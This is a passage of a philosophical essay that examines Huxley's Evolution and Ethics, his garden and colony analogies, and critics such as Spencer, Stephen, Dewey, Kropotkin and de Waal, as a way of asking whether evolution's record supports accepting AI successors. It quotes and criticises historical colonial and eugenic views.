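The best reply to Huxley and Bostrom is that parts of evolution's record are impressive. It began with chemistry and produced creatures who write music and feel sorry for strangers. The Spectator made a similar argument in 1893, saying that evolution was as much at work in producing the moral law as in shaping the falcon's beak. It argued that our minds and consciences came out of dangerous natural forces, and that we could trust the power that produced them, by which it meant God's providence, to help us master the rest of those forces. A reader who leaves out providence has to judge evolution's record on its own merits.

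Bostrom accepted that the evolutionary record looks like progress, but he warned that we can only see a history that produced observers. Suppose that on 999 of every 1,000 planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who could ask about its history. Observers would exist only on the remaining planet, and they would look back on an unbroken run of success. We would see the same history whether minds like ours were almost certain to evolve or almost certain not to, so we can't tell which is true from the mere fact that we exist.

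This filter explains why anyone who asks the question will find intelligence in their past, but it doesn't explain our capacity for sympathy, since a thoroughly cruel species could ask the question too. That capacity might therefore be some evidence in evolution's favor. But evolution also shaped us, the ones judging the evidence. Lions able to do philosophy might regard infanticide as an ordinary part of family life and think that evolution had done very well.

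Some past progress may also have had causes other than selection. Bostrom's examples of progress include the gains in health, knowledge and wealth of the past few hundred years. Huxley argued that English civilisation had changed enormously since the Tudors while the inborn qualities of the English had stayed much the same, because the struggle for existence had been too restrained in that time to have much selective effect. If he was right, the gains came from people changing their laws, tools and ideas, and they are not evidence that it is safe to leave things to selection. Even a long run of real progress could end, as Huxley expected it to when the Earth cooled.

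To use the record as evidence, its defenders would need cases that the filter didn't select. Several groups of animals evolved greater intelligence independently, and it would help to know whether they generally became kinder too. The chimpanzee raids suggest they may not have. Bostrom thought that only a much more careful study of the details of our evolutionary history could overcome the filter, and he didn't attempt one.

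They would also need to show that whatever made people kind will also make AIs kind. Huxley traced sympathy partly to the affection between parents and children, which grew stronger because human infancy is so long, and partly to our habit of imitating others' actions and feelings. Software that copies itself has no infancy, but AI systems do learn by imitating human writing, so the habit of imitation might have some counterpart in them. Even then, an imitation of kindness would have to survive competition with systems that had dropped it. And if consciousness is part of what we value, they would have to show that conscious systems outcompete unconscious ones.

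Anyone who had all this evidence could judge AI successors directly, by whether they were likely to be conscious and kind, and would hardly need to appeal to the trend.

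## The cosmic process, the ethical process and the garden

After objecting to taking morals from evolution, Huxley says two pages later in the lecture what people should do instead. He says that a society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", not by imitating it or running away from it. He thought the Buddhist and Stoic sages had run away, since they responded to a painful world by trying to stop wanting anything from it.

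Huxley used *the cosmic process* to mean the evolution of all nature, including stars and planets. Among living things it mainly takes the form of the struggle for existence, and this struggle is nearly always what he means when he writes of combating the process. Nobody could combat the whole process, which includes gravity and the growth of wheat. He thought our ancestors won the struggle partly through qualities they shared with the ape and the tiger, such as cunning, curiosity and ferocity when opposed. Many of these qualities became defects once people lived in organised societies. Civilised people now call these ape and tiger impulses sins, and they punish the worst of the resulting acts "by axe and rope".

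The *ethical process* is the growth of sympathy, conscience and law, which restrains the struggle within a society. In the lecture, Huxley uses the term for whatever replaces the cosmic process as a society advances, favouring the ethically best people over those who happen to be the fittest. In the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics*, he uses it more narrowly, for the development of early social feelings into conscience. The two descriptions are consistent if law and morals grow out of conscience, which is roughly what he believed. In an 1888 essay he used milder language than "combat", writing that the ethical man devotes his best energies to "setting limits to the struggle" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited*).

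### The walled garden

Three or four years before Huxley wrote the Prolegomena, a wall was built around a patch of the downs by his house at Eastbourne. Gardeners cleared away the native plants inside and put in vegetables, fruit trees and flowers, many of them from distant countries. Huxley called the land outside the wall the *state of nature* and the garden a *state of art*. He used "art" to mean anything people make by skill, from a flint tool to a cathedral.

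In the state of nature, the plants that survive are the ones that suit the conditions, whereas a gardener makes the conditions suit the plants. He limits their number, gives each one enough room and food, and shelters it from the weather. A greenhouse, for example, lets him keep tomatoes alive through a Sussex January without breeding them to withstand the cold.

The garden lasts only as long as someone tends it. If the gardener left, Huxley wrote, the walls would decay, animals would trample and eat the plants, and native weeds would choke whatever remained. In a century or two, little would be left except foundations. The weeds are therefore fitter in the biological sense, but the gardener still prefers the garden plants.

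Huxley argued that improvement can continue after the struggle has stopped, though supporters of competition might say that nothing improves without it. He held that evolution requires variation and inheritance, and that struggle is only one way of selecting among the variations. Gardeners turned wild kale into the cabbage, and a small wild flower into the prize pansy, by keeping the plants they liked and destroying the rest.

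But "improvement" here means coming closer to the gardener's idea of what is useful or beautiful, and he can't get that idea from the garden. Another gardener might prefer gorse and build a wall to keep cabbages out, and he would be resisting the state of nature just as successfully. The example proves that people can suspend the struggle for existence and still get results, but their idea of a good result has to come from another source.

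### The colony and its administrator

Huxley next applied the garden analogy to people. He imagined a shipload of English colonists landing in Tasmania in the mid-eighteenth century. They clear the native vegetation, kill or drive away the animals, and bring in English grain, fruit trees, sheep and cattle. The colony will last if they work hard and cooperate, but if they are lazy or quarrel among themselves, the "native savage" will destroy them and their settlement will vanish within a few decades.

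He then put an administrator in charge, as far above human beings in power and intelligence as they are above their cattle. The administrator runs the colony as a gardener runs a garden. He starts by "extirpating and excluding the native rivals, whether men, beasts, or plants". He guarantees every colonist a living and makes laws to stop the strong and the cunning from taking it away. Houses, drains, roads and bridges protect the colonists from the climate and the land. He also selects among the colonists to increase the proportion who are brave, hard-working and good at cooperating. Eventually they live in something like the garden of Eden, with no struggle for existence among them.

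The "men" among the native rivals are the Tasmanians. Huxley assumes that the colonists will wipe out or expel an entire people, and he lists that people with animals and weeds. He knew that this had really happened, because in an 1890 letter quoted by Goslee he named the British colonist as the main agent of the native people's extirpation. The Prolegomena contains no protest about it. *Jungle versus Garden* observes that Huxley's garden seems to exist only in Europe and its colonies, while other peoples count as part of nature. It also quotes his 1888 remark that savages such as the Tasmanians were "little better than animals".

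The garden makes the point about conditions without the colony. But the colony shows more clearly that people may treat one another with perfect justice while treating outsiders as weeds. To the Tasmanians, the colony's ethical process would have been hard to tell apart from the struggle for existence. Calling a place a garden doesn't establish that the gardener had any right to the land, and this matters whether one pictures AI as gardener, plant or weed.

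Huxley himself worried about the colony's population. The better the administrator does his job, the fewer colonists die young and the faster their numbers grow. Suppose 1,000 colonists land on an island that can feed 16,000, and their number doubles every 25 years. The island is full after a century. The colonists must then compete for food, the struggle for existence returns, and the peace that made the colony possible breaks down.

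An administrator guided by "purely scientific considerations" would deal with overpopulation as a gardener deals with surplus seedlings. He would remove the "superfluous", meaning the incurably ill, the infirm old, the weak or deformed, and any infants beyond the number required. Only the strong and healthy would have children, in couples matched like breeding cattle. Huxley said he knew of no other radical cure, but he described this one to show supporters of selective breeding where their principle led, not to recommend it.

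As Goslee points out, Huxley disapproved of birth control and never considered it for the colony, so the administrator has to start culling. This omission is odd, because the gardener begins by limiting how much his plants multiply. If the colonists agreed to have about two children each, there would be no surplus to remove. Culling and struggle are therefore not the only options, but Huxley still needed an answer to those of his contemporaries who wanted to breed better citizens.

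### Why Huxley rejected the administrator's cure

Part of Huxley's answer was that no human being is clever enough to choose who is fit. In the Prolegomena, he doubted that anyone could sort a hundred children into future good and bad citizens. Many qualities appear only when adult life puts people under strain, and by then they may already have had children. The same quality can also turn out well or badly, depending on circumstances. Generosity does a rich man credit but may ruin a poor one, and the daring that makes a great financier could, with worse luck, get him hanged. Huxley also wondered whether people who talked about eliminating the unfit had ever looked honestly at their own lives, since almost everyone can remember an occasion or two when he could easily have been counted among them.

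A government that tried to breed people selectively would be made up of the same sort of people it was selecting. Huxley compared this to asking pigeons to be their own Sir John Sebright, the well-known breeder. He had no doubt that self-appointed "saviours of society" would be ruthless enough, but he thought choosing this work showed they had no intelligence to spare.

Huxley also argued that choosing whom to remove would destroy the sympathy that holds a society together. Anyone who consistently believed in removing the weak would have to consider medicine a black art, because doctors keep the unfit alive. Without sympathy, only self-interest would restrain people, and Huxley thought it a weak restraint. He observed that firm believers in hell risk eternal punishment every day, yet avoid doing things their friends would despise.

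These two arguments differ in scope. The argument about intelligence is a reason against choosing people in order to improve the stock. It has less force if the only aim is to reduce numbers, because, as Goslee notes, some of the colonists would have to go in any case. A lottery could pick them without any judgement of character. The argument also fails if the chooser is more than human, as Huxley's imaginary administrator was and as some people expect AI to be.

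The argument about sympathy holds however wise the chooser or fair the lottery, because people who got used to seeing their neighbours put away would still be damaged. Huxley did not take the reasoning further, but it also implies that colonists who had just cleared an island of its inhabitants would already have had long practice in suppressing their sympathy.

### How conscience grows

To explain the origin of the sympathy that holds a society together, Huxley began with bees. The bees in a hive don't compete with one another for food, and each does its share of the work for the good of all. A worker bee's body suits it only for a worker's tasks. No human being is born fit only to be a farm labourer or only to be a landowner, and all people want to enjoy themselves whether or not it suits anyone else. A human society therefore needs a check on its members that a hive doesn't.

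According to the Prolegomena, the check starts with the affection between parents and children but depends even more on imitation. People copy one another's feelings as well as their gestures and voices. Huxley called man an "emotional chameleon" who takes on the mood of those around him without deciding to, and sometimes against his own sense of right. For example, a person may laugh at a cruel joke because everyone else is laughing.

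Creatures who pick up feelings so easily care a great deal about how others feel towards them. Huxley doubted that any philosopher could know that a street boy despised him without being a little irritated. He cited the biblical story of Haman, the Persian king's chief minister, who could not enjoy his wealth and honours because one man at the palace gate refused to stand in his presence. Huxley thought this fear of what others think restrains people more than fear of the law does.

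Huxley thought conscience develops through years of practice. From early childhood, people constantly judge others by their own feelings and themselves by the feelings of others. In time, they associate certain acts with approval or disapproval as firmly as they associate words with their meanings. A boy who has often been in trouble for hitting his sister will eventually feel bad about it before anyone has noticed. Huxley borrowed the economist and philosopher Adam Smith's name for this inner judge, "the man within", and called him the watchman of society. He gave most of the credit for the theory to Smith and the physician David Hartley, who had worked it out long before Darwin.

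This is a believable account of why people feel bound by their society's standards, but it doesn't show that those standards are good. A boy who grew up among pickpockets could learn by the same steps to feel ashamed of handing back a purse.

Huxley also did not think that more self-restraint is always better. He applied the golden rule, "Do as you would be done by", to a man who has just been robbed. If the victim puts himself in the robber's place, he finds that he strongly wants to stay out of prison. Huxley argued that following the rule strictly would leave the law unenforced, and that a society that obeyed it would fall to its enemies. He thought people could live by it, even in part, only "under the protection of a society which repudiates it". He asked what would become of a garden if the gardener treated the slugs and weeds as he would like to be treated in their place.

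A defender of the golden rule can reasonably reply that the victim can also put himself in the place of the next traveller the robber might attack, who would want the robber in prison. Huxley is more convincing when he makes the more modest point that a society would not last if it never used force against those who prey on it. His question about the slugs is less comfortable to read after the Tasmanian example, where people are among the weeds to be removed.

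Huxley concluded in his 1894 preface that every person has to find a balance between self-assertion and self-restraint that suits his character and circumstances. A society would be destroyed from outside if it gave up self-assertion, and from within if self-assertion dominated.

### Where Huxley's "ought" comes from

Huxley says in the lecture that virtue involves conduct that is "in all respects" opposed to the conduct that brings success in the struggle for existence. This could be read as an argument that we should do the opposite of what nature does because nature is cruel. That argument would be no better than Spencer's argument that we should do what nature does, since both derive a duty directly from a fact about nature.

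Doing the opposite of nature would also be bad advice, because anyone who always followed it would have to neglect their children. In an 1890 essay that Goslee quotes, Huxley described a tigress who behaves as if she had duties towards her cubs.

The lecture doesn't depend on the inference. It relies instead on the duty that Huxley had taken for granted before he made his objections, to use whatever "power of bettering things" we have. His case for combating the cosmic process can then go like this:

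1. We ought to use whatever power we have to make life better.
2. Unrestrained struggle among the members of a society makes their lives worse.
3. People can restrain it, through law, custom and education, without doing more harm than the struggle does.
4. So people ought to restrain it.

Premises 2 and 3 are mostly factual, apart from the words "better", "worse" and "harm". Premise 1 is the bridge premise, and Huxley could have kept it even if he had believed that species never change. Similarly, he thought the Stoics' ethics would have been the same whatever theory of the universe they had held.

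Huxley's only support for premise 1 was that, to his knowledge, nobody professes to doubt it, which is an appeal to agreement and not a proof. The reviewer for Oxford Magazine noticed this and called him an intuitionist, meaning someone who believes we recognise basic moral truths directly rather than deriving them from anything else. The reviewer remarked that the habits of wolves and hyenas had not taught Huxley the difference between good and evil. According to *Jungle versus Garden*, Huxley told Romanes that this reviewer was about the only critic he had met who understood his drift.

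In a letter of November 1892, Huxley gave a more practical account, in which moral duty consists in following the rules that contribute to the welfare of society. He held that people can discover those rules by observation and experiment, as they discover other laws of nature. Observation can show that a town with drains has less typhoid, but not that typhoid matters or whose typhoid matters, so this account also needs something like premise 1.

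In the letter, Huxley also mentions an innate sense of moral beauty and ugliness, which some people have strongly and others lack altogether. For those who lack it and don't respond to punishment, he saw no remedy except "shutting up, or extirpation". This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote less than two years later about the dangers of removing the unfit.

In the Prolegomena, Huxley jokes about a philosophical drone who sees worker bees toil from the moment they hatch and concludes that an eternal moral principle must be innate in each of them. A biologist sees only a mechanism shaped by the struggle for existence. A critic could reply that Huxley's own certainty about bettering things may be the same kind of mechanism.

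It may well be, but explaining how the belief arose wouldn't refute it, as with the sense of beauty. Despite the joke, premise 1 is still a belief that nearly everyone shares and that Huxley could not prove to someone who rejected it. He did at least state his premise, unlike most defenders of the trend argument. A successionist might accept premise 1 and reply that AI successors would make things better. The argument would then be about what "better" means and for whom, which the direction of evolution would not decide.

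### How much "combat" the premise supports

The duty to make things better is a reason to combat the struggle only where the struggle makes things worse. Huxley himself did not want to stop every kind of competition. He argued in the Prolegomena that most people in a rich country now compete for the means of enjoyment, such as money and position, rather than the means of existence. He guessed that at most 5% of the population still lived in anything like the struggle found in nature. Among the rest, success came from energy, industry, intellect, persistence and at least enough sympathy to understand other people. He thought competition did society good insofar as it gave wealth and influence to people with these qualities, although he complained that artificial arrangements kept plenty of fools and knaves at the top.

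In his own *Evolution and Ethics*, Dewey asked why people should fight the struggle for existence if, as Huxley says, it has already ended within civilised societies. The garden analogy offers a fair answer. A well-kept bed has no weeds because somebody keeps pulling them up, and likewise the struggle would return if people stopped enforcing the laws that hold it back.

Another of Dewey's objections is harder to answer. He pointed out that courage, patience and enterprise are forms of self-assertion, and that self-sacrifice takes more strength than selfishness does. Someone who gives up comfort and reputation to push through a reform is asserting himself about as hard as anyone can. On Dewey's view, the impulses we inherit from animals are the material of all conduct, and training decides whether that conduct is good or bad. Huxley's own preface comes close to agreeing. If Dewey was right,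 Huxley's "in all respects" is an exaggeration, and people have to combat only the use of these impulses against one another.

Huxley also put limits on what the combat can achieve. He ruled out perfection, because people will go on making mistakes and every child is born with the instinct of unlimited self-assertion and has to learn self-restraint from the beginning. He didn't promise that self-restraint would make them happy, though he thought it might be "something much better" than happiness.

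Huxley also ruled out a final victory over the cosmic process. Even if all humanity joined in one perfectly just state, it would still have to deal with the rest of nature and its own growing numbers. If the climate of the age of dinosaurs came back, the most skilful gardener in England would have to give up apples and gooseberries. The writer Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that this was not a cheerful prospect, and feared that humanity would lose a fight with the cosmos.

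Huxley agreed with him about the very long run, since he expected the state of nature to take over again as the Earth declined. But he saw no limit to how far intelligence and will might improve the conditions of life before then, over a period longer than recorded history. He thought human nature might improve too, since the intelligence that had turned the brother of the wolf into a sheepdog ought to be able to do something about people's own savagery.

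Huxley did not think that everything natural is bad. The lecture describes the cosmic process as full of wonder and beauty as well as pain, and that process produced the parental affection from which conscience grows. Many of the plants in his garden grew wild elsewhere, so the gardener depends on nature for what he plants.

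## Whether morality can oppose the nature that produced it

The gardener and his dislike of weeds are both products of evolution. Several of Huxley's first readers therefore thought he had contradicted himself by saying that morality combats the cosmic process. They reasoned that if human beings are part of nature, their morality is part of that process, and a process can't combat itself. If morality instead comes from outside nature, there is something in human beings that evolution doesn't explain, and Huxley had spent thirty years arguing the opposite.

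Some readers hoped Huxley would give up the claim that morality had evolved. The biologist St George Mivart, a Catholic, held that the human body had evolved but that intellect and conscience were gifts from God. According to Goslee, Mivart welcomed the lecture as a vindication of this view. Huxley's jokes must have encouraged such readings among his friends. In *Letters and Diary 1893*, for example, he told Lord Farrer that the lecture was an effort to give a scientific foundation to the doctrine that Satan is "Prince of the world".

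In the Prolegomena, Huxley wrote that man's morals are as purely a product of the cosmic process as "the humblest weed", but he rejected the assumption that one part of nature can't oppose another.

### The string, the bridge and the governor

Huxley's simplest example, in a footnote, is a man trying to break a piece of string by pulling on both ends. His right arm works against his left, although both get their energy from the same source.

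His other example was the Forth Bridge, a then new railway bridge in Scotland. Wind strains it slightly, tides weaken its foundations, and temperature changes make its parts rub and wear. If the engineers stopped repairing it, it would eventually fall into the river. The bridge, the engineers and the wind are all products of the cosmic process. Huxley added that such products oppose one another even where there are no people, through the struggle for existence.

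These examples answer the charge of contradiction, which depends on using "the cosmic process" in two senses. Morality is part of the cosmic process if the phrase means everything that happens in the universe. But morality combats the struggle for existence, which is only one part of that process. Huxley wrote to Seth in October 1893 that he couldn't understand what his critics were dreaming of. He said they might as well claim that artifice does not oppose nature because it is part of nature in the broadest sense.

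Huxley's examples prove only that a product of nature can oppose nature, not that either side deserves to win. When a man pulls on a string with both hands, his arms work against each other, but neither arm is better than the other. A bridge withstands the wind and tide, but an invading army could use it.

In a note to the lecture, Huxley offered a third comparison, with the governor of a steam engine. A common type has two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Huxley wrote that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process it checks, just as the governor is part of the engine.

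In the note, Huxley also describes the beginnings of this check in other animals. Birds and mammals often seem to form societies only because they like one another's company. Fighting restrains individuals that assert themselves too much, and love and fear make the animals give up some of their self-will. In the lecture itself, Huxley says that wolves could not hunt in packs without a real, though unexpressed, understanding that they should not attack one another.

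Critics in 1893 called the governor note Note 19, but it is Note 20 in the 1894 reprint, apparently because Huxley added a new Note 19, dated 1894, with the reference for his old example of the cooling climate. The older number also appears in a letter he sent Romanes three weeks before the lecture. Huxley agreed with him about "note 19" as far as the complete argument was concerned, but said that enlarging the final pages would make an open collision with Spencer and with the orthodox more likely. If he meant the governor note, as he probably did, he had the qualification ready before anyone attacked him. Putting it at the back of the pamphlet was still a mistake, because it made a central part of his position look like an admission.

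An anonymous reviewer in The Athenæum, a London weekly, raised a better objection to the governor comparison. Goslee reports that the reviewer asked why a governor should oppose the machine altogether, when its job is to adjust how the machine runs to get the best results. The reviewer was right, because a governor that opposed the engine at every step would stop it. The comparison fits Huxley's milder remarks about setting limits to the struggle, but not his claim that virtue is opposed to it "in all respects".

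Huxley's comparison of morality to a steam engine's governor explains how a process can contain its own check, but something outside the process has to set that check. A governor can hold an engine at a hundred turns a minute or at fifty. One mill owner may want the faster speed and another the slower, so the "best results" depend on what the owner wants.

### Spencer's question

Spencer replied in The Athenæum on 5 August 1893. He asked what had produced the ethical man if the cosmic process had not, and he used the governor note to show that Huxley knew the answer. According to Goslee, most of the letter listed passages in which Spencer had himself called for restraints on individuals or said that parental altruism has been as essential as egoism since the dawn of life. Spencer concluded that Huxley could not have meant to oppose his views.

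Spencer had some reason to complain about Huxley's attack on "fanatical individualism", which named no one but naturally made readers think of him. Spencer had written twenty years earlier that the creatures that survive are often inferior by human standards, and he thought people had a duty to mitigate the evils of the struggle. On both points he was closer to Huxley than their quarrel suggests.

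But Spencer's question doesn't undermine Huxley's argument, because Huxley agreed with Spencer on the answer. As with the thief and the philanthropist, we can't work out whose morals to imitate from knowing where those morals came from.

Huxley had always maintained that evolution accounts for morality, but he denied that it can be adopted as an ethical principle. He explained the difference most clearly in March 1894, in a reply to Thomas Common, who had written to him about Nietzsche's works, and said that people fail to tell the two questions apart (*Letters and Diary 1894*). Similarly, a historian might explain why a country drives on the left without giving it a reason to continue.

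### Development or reversal

Leslie Stephen accepted that morality is new, but thought Huxley was wrong to describe it as a fight against evolution. He saw it as a further development of something the struggle for existence had always contained.

Stephen began by noting that wolves would starve if they ate all the sheep, and that both would starve if the sheep ate all the grass. Every species therefore depends on others even while it competes with them, and he called this dependence a system of "tacit alliances". The alliances are closer within a species. A bird that deserts her nest escapes many dangers, but if every bird did so, there would soon be no birds. Stephen called staying with the nest *de facto* altruism, since it helps others at some risk to the bird, whether or not she intends it to.

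Stephen argued that human beings recognise these alliances and extend them. A man doesn't scalp the first stranger he meets in the street, because he doesn't expect the stranger to scalp him. Peace that once covered only a family now covers millions in a modern state. Morality proper begins with sympathy, when people want others to be happy for the others' own sake. Stephen admitted that this involves "a new principle", but said that outwardly the conduct is the same as before. Only a human mother knows what she is doing when she risks her life for her young, but an animal mother takes the same risk.

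Much of this is convincing, and it agrees with Huxley's account of how conscience grows out of parental affection. But the conduct doesn't always stay the same. The bird guards her own eggs, while a person moved by sympathy may hide a stranger's child from soldiers, at great risk to her own children and with no benefit to her group. "Combat" is a reasonable word for this, because sympathy is working against the effect that explains why it evolved.

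The alliances Stephen described can also be very one-sided. Two species can depend on each other while one decides when the other dies. He remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without it there would be hardly any pigs. It gets a good sty and plenty to eat but dies young, and Stephen thought the pig "makes a good bargain of it".

Stephen also disagreed with Huxley's claim that the ethical process aims at fitting as many people as possible to survive, answering that the planet has room for only so many. Huxley had also described the aim as the survival of the ethically best. The Spectator had already pointed out that these aims differ, since the second seems to require judging people's worth before saving them from early death. It preferred the first as humbler and more Christian. Huxley never properly reconciled the two aims.

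Stephen's own test was whether conduct strengthens the race. He wrote that he would repudiate any rule of conduct that really weakened a race's vitality, and he applied this to the conquest of America. He called the Europeans' methods of killing detestable, but he also asked whether it was better for a country to hold "a million red men or twenty millions of civilised whites". He observed that all the natives of a hundred years before would be dead by now in any case, though the same is true of the victims of any massacre a century old.

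But Stephen did not apply the test consistently. At the end of the essay he says the use of morality is to humanise the struggle and minimise the suffering of those who lose it. Anyone who wants the losers to suffer less is judging the struggle by something other than who wins. Seth thought Stephen's statement came very near to admitting Huxley's main contention.

Huxley apparently agreed. In October 1894, he wrote to Stephen that he saw no real difference between their views, except that Stephen charitably overlooked "the general immorality of the cosmos" because it had produced morality in one small part of its domain.

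### Is nature an enemy or merely indifferent?

"Immorality" went further than Huxley had gone in 1888, when he called nature non-moral. He describes nature both ways in the lecture, saying that the cosmic process "has no sort of relation to moral ends" but also calling cosmic nature the headquarters of the enemy of ethical nature. The reviewer in The Athenæum objected that nature could hardly be both indifferent to morality and wholly evil.

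Huxley can be defended if "enemy" is a figure of speech. A town can fight a flood even though the flood has no intentions. Stephen similarly argued that a wolf has neither mercy nor malice, since it has no more idea of a sheep's feelings than a man has of a potato's. The sheep's suffering may still be bad, and people may have reason to prevent it, even though nobody is to blame.

The phrase "no sort of relation" is harder to defend. Seth pointed out that nature does favour some virtues, because people who drink or eat to excess tend to fall ill. He added that nature supports only a few virtues in this way, mostly temperance and energy, and gives little support to truthfulness or justice. This support might also disappear if conditions changed.

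George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, thought Huxley was too mild. According to Goslee, Williams argued in 1988 that the cosmic process is immoral, not merely amoral. By then biologists had explained much of animals' helpful behaviour by its benefits to the helper's genes. An animal that feeds its sister's young helps spread genes it shares with them, and one that helps a neighbour may get help in return. Williams regarded such cases as extensions of selfishness. He also pointed to infanticide, as when a male langur monkey takes over a troop and kills infants that another male fathered.

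These facts make nature look worse, but natural selection is still not an agent that could have chosen otherwise. Calling it wicked rather than indifferent also makes no practical difference, because anyone with a duty to reduce suffering has equal reason to act either way.

### Two meanings of "nature"

Seth agreed with Spencer and Stephen that Huxley was technically wrong, because human beings are part of the universe and cannot rebel against it from outside. But he thought Spencer and Stephen made a worse mistake by using "nature" in its widest sense, which includes human beings, and then describing it by the laws that govern everything except human beings.

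Seth's example was Thomas Hardy's novel *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. Tess, who is unmarried and has lost her virginity, walks through the woods at night feeling guilty among the innocent birds and rabbits. Hardy comments that she has broken an accepted social law, but no law known to her surroundings. Seth rejected the comparison because rabbits don't marry, so their lack of a rule about marriage is irrelevant to Tess. He quoted Matthew Arnold's reply to the French writer Ernest Renan's remark that nature cares nothing about chastity. Arnold answered that *human* nature cares about it a great deal.

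One can accept Seth's argument while disliking his views on chastity. If nature includes people, it also includes their promises, laws and feelings of guilt, so following nature no longer means imitating other animals. If nature excludes people, then they can act against it.

Seth traced the mistake to a habit of explaining things only by what came before them. Explaining morality by the behaviour of animals that had none leaves out the features that need explaining, such as self-consciousness and a sense of responsibility. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't prove that morality could not have evolved from something that was not moral. Eyes, for example, can see even though they evolved from tissue that could not.

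Seth argued that the universe must have a purpose that makes it worth existing, that we find such a purpose only in moral and spiritual life, and that this life must therefore be the purpose of the universe. He admitted that this was more a conviction than a demonstration. The universe may have no purpose, however much people want it to have one. Based on a report of a talk Seth had given, Huxley thanked him warmly for understanding and defending Huxley's lecture, but he didn't draw the same conclusion.

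### Dewey's gardener

John Dewey thought the garden was a good illustration but that Huxley had drawn the wrong lesson from it. In his own *Evolution and Ethics*, Dewey pointed out that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another, rather than setting himself against nature. His vegetables may be foreign to that plot, but they grow well elsewhere, and the water and sunlight he gives them are ordinary. Dewey concluded that man is an organ of the cosmic process "in effecting its own progress".

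Dewey agreed with Huxley that moral life is a struggle, but he described the two sides differently, drawing on Huxley's own phrase about people using the axe and rope against "the fittest of former days". He saw it as a struggle between habits that suited past conditions and the demands of present ones. A quick temper that may have served a hunter well may ruin a schoolteacher. The schoolteacher has to redirect his temper rather than destroy it, because destroying it would also take away some of his energy.

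Dewey applied this to the first land animals. Their ancestors had lived surrounded by water, and on land water became only one condition of life among several. The animals still needed it, and only their relation to it had changed. But an "embryonic Huxley", he wrote, might have announced that the future of animal life depended on combating the natural process that had previously sustained it.

Dewey argued that millions of years from now, even the highest habits of the 1890s could be as much of an obstacle as the impulses of the ape and the tiger were in his own day. He thought human beings differ from other animals because they can foresee the change and prepare for it, while animals depended on lucky variations.

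His account is better than Huxley's because it doesn't divide a person into a good half and an animal half, and because it explains why the same impulse can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. Huxley could accept most of it and keep his argument, since a bridge still falls down without maintenance, whichever part of nature the engineers use to maintain it.

But bad people also use one part of nature to control another. A doctor can steady a patient's heart with foxglove, and a poisoner can kill with it. Both are organs of the cosmic process in Dewey's sense, so he needs a standard to call only the doctor's work "progress". His standard, fitness for the whole of the conditions, fails where those conditions include a cruel society. His advice to readapt old habits is sensible, but there are usually several ways to do it. The man with the temper could become a persistent reformer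 or an effective debt collector.

### Kropotkin, de Waal and the evolution of kindness

The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued that Huxley had the facts wrong. In 1890 he began a series of articles in reply to Huxley's essay of 1888, and later collected them as *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young man he had travelled through Siberia expecting to see animals of the same species fighting bitterly for food, but he more often saw them struggling together against snow, cold and hunger. He concluded that mutual aid is as much a product of evolution as competition is, and that it does more to help a species flourish.

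Kropotkin's evidence of cooperation among animals is a serious correction to the 1888 essay, where Huxley had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. It is a weaker objection to the lecture and the Prolegomena, where Huxley described wolves keeping the peace within the pack and families outlasting others by staying together. He said there that the ethical process helps a society in its struggle against nature and other societies, and opposes the struggle only among its own members. Kropotkin's evidence also covers only the animals that cooperate, and not those harmed by their cooperation, such as the deer that a wolf pack hunts.

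The primatologist Frans de Waal renewed the attack in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). He used the term "veneer theory" for the view that morality is a thin coating over a selfish and brutal nature, and named Huxley as its source. If human nature were like that, de Waal asked, where would people get the strength to overcome it? He compared such people to piranhas deciding to become vegetarian. He thought human morality grew out of emotions people share with other primates.

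In one of the experiments he relied on, published in 1964, the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then arranged for one chain to also shock another monkey in plain view. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve, going hungry the whole time. The two monkeys may have felt for the one being shocked or simply found its distress unpleasant to watch, but either way its pain mattered enough to them to outweigh food.

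De Waal and Sarah Brosnan reported a different experiment in 2003, with five female capuchin monkeys. The monkeys readily traded the experimenter a token for a piece of cucumber as long as a partner beside them got cucumber too. When the partner got a grape for the same token, they refused much more often, either keeping the token or rejecting the cucumber. Other researchers have argued that the monkeys were merely frustrated at seeing a better food they couldn't have. Even if they did resent the unequal rewards, each resented her own smaller share, which is different from minding that someone else has too little.

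"Veneer theory" fairly describes some of Huxley's language, especially the ape and the tiger, but it poorly describes the Prolegomena, where conscience develops from parental affection and the habit of feeling what others feel. Huxley would answer the question about piranhas by saying that humans inherited sympathy as well as greed, and can use the sympathy to resist the greed. He and de Waal disagree mainly about how much of each humans inherited.

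De Waal's book includes replies by several critics. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thought the veneer picture made little sense, but that sympathetic animals still fall short of morality because they cannot ask whether a motive is a good reason for acting and then act on the answer. Peter Singer agreed that people share their social instincts with other primates, but he argued that the idea that a stranger's interests count as much as a friend's comes from reason. That idea often goes against the instincts, which favour relatives and members of one's own group. Philip Kitcher pointed out that there are many kinds of altruism, and that finding one in chimpanzees leaves most of the development of human morality unexplained.

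### Choosing among evolved tendencies

Suppose a headteacher has one scholarship to give, and the applicants are her nephew and a stranger's daughter who has done better work. She wants to help her nephew, and she also wants to be fair. Affection for relatives evolved, and if de Waal is right, so did the beginnings of a sense of fairness. She could know the full history of both feelings and still not know who should get the scholarship.

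She might ask which feeling is older, more common among primates, or more useful for leaving descendants. Affection for relatives probably wins on all three counts, but most people would still say she should give the scholarship to the girl. They would point to the purpose of a scholarship or what the school owes its pupils. Huxley's duty to make things better was meant to cover such reasons, although she can't tell from that duty alone how much weight to give a nephew.

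Huxley's critics were right that morality is part of nature, but Huxley was right that people can still use it against other parts of nature. They can resist an evolutionary trend without claiming to stand outside evolution. People who want AI successors and people who want to prevent them are equally products of the cosmic process, so neither side can win the argument by pointing this out.

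## Moore's naturalistic fallacy

People on both sides of the dispute over AI successors are products of evolution, so they have to argue about whether such successors would be *better*, and that depends partly on what the word means. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore accused most moral philosophers of the *naturalistic fallacy*, the mistake of defining "good" as some other property, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved". Herbert Spencer was one of his main examples.

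### What Moore meant by "good"

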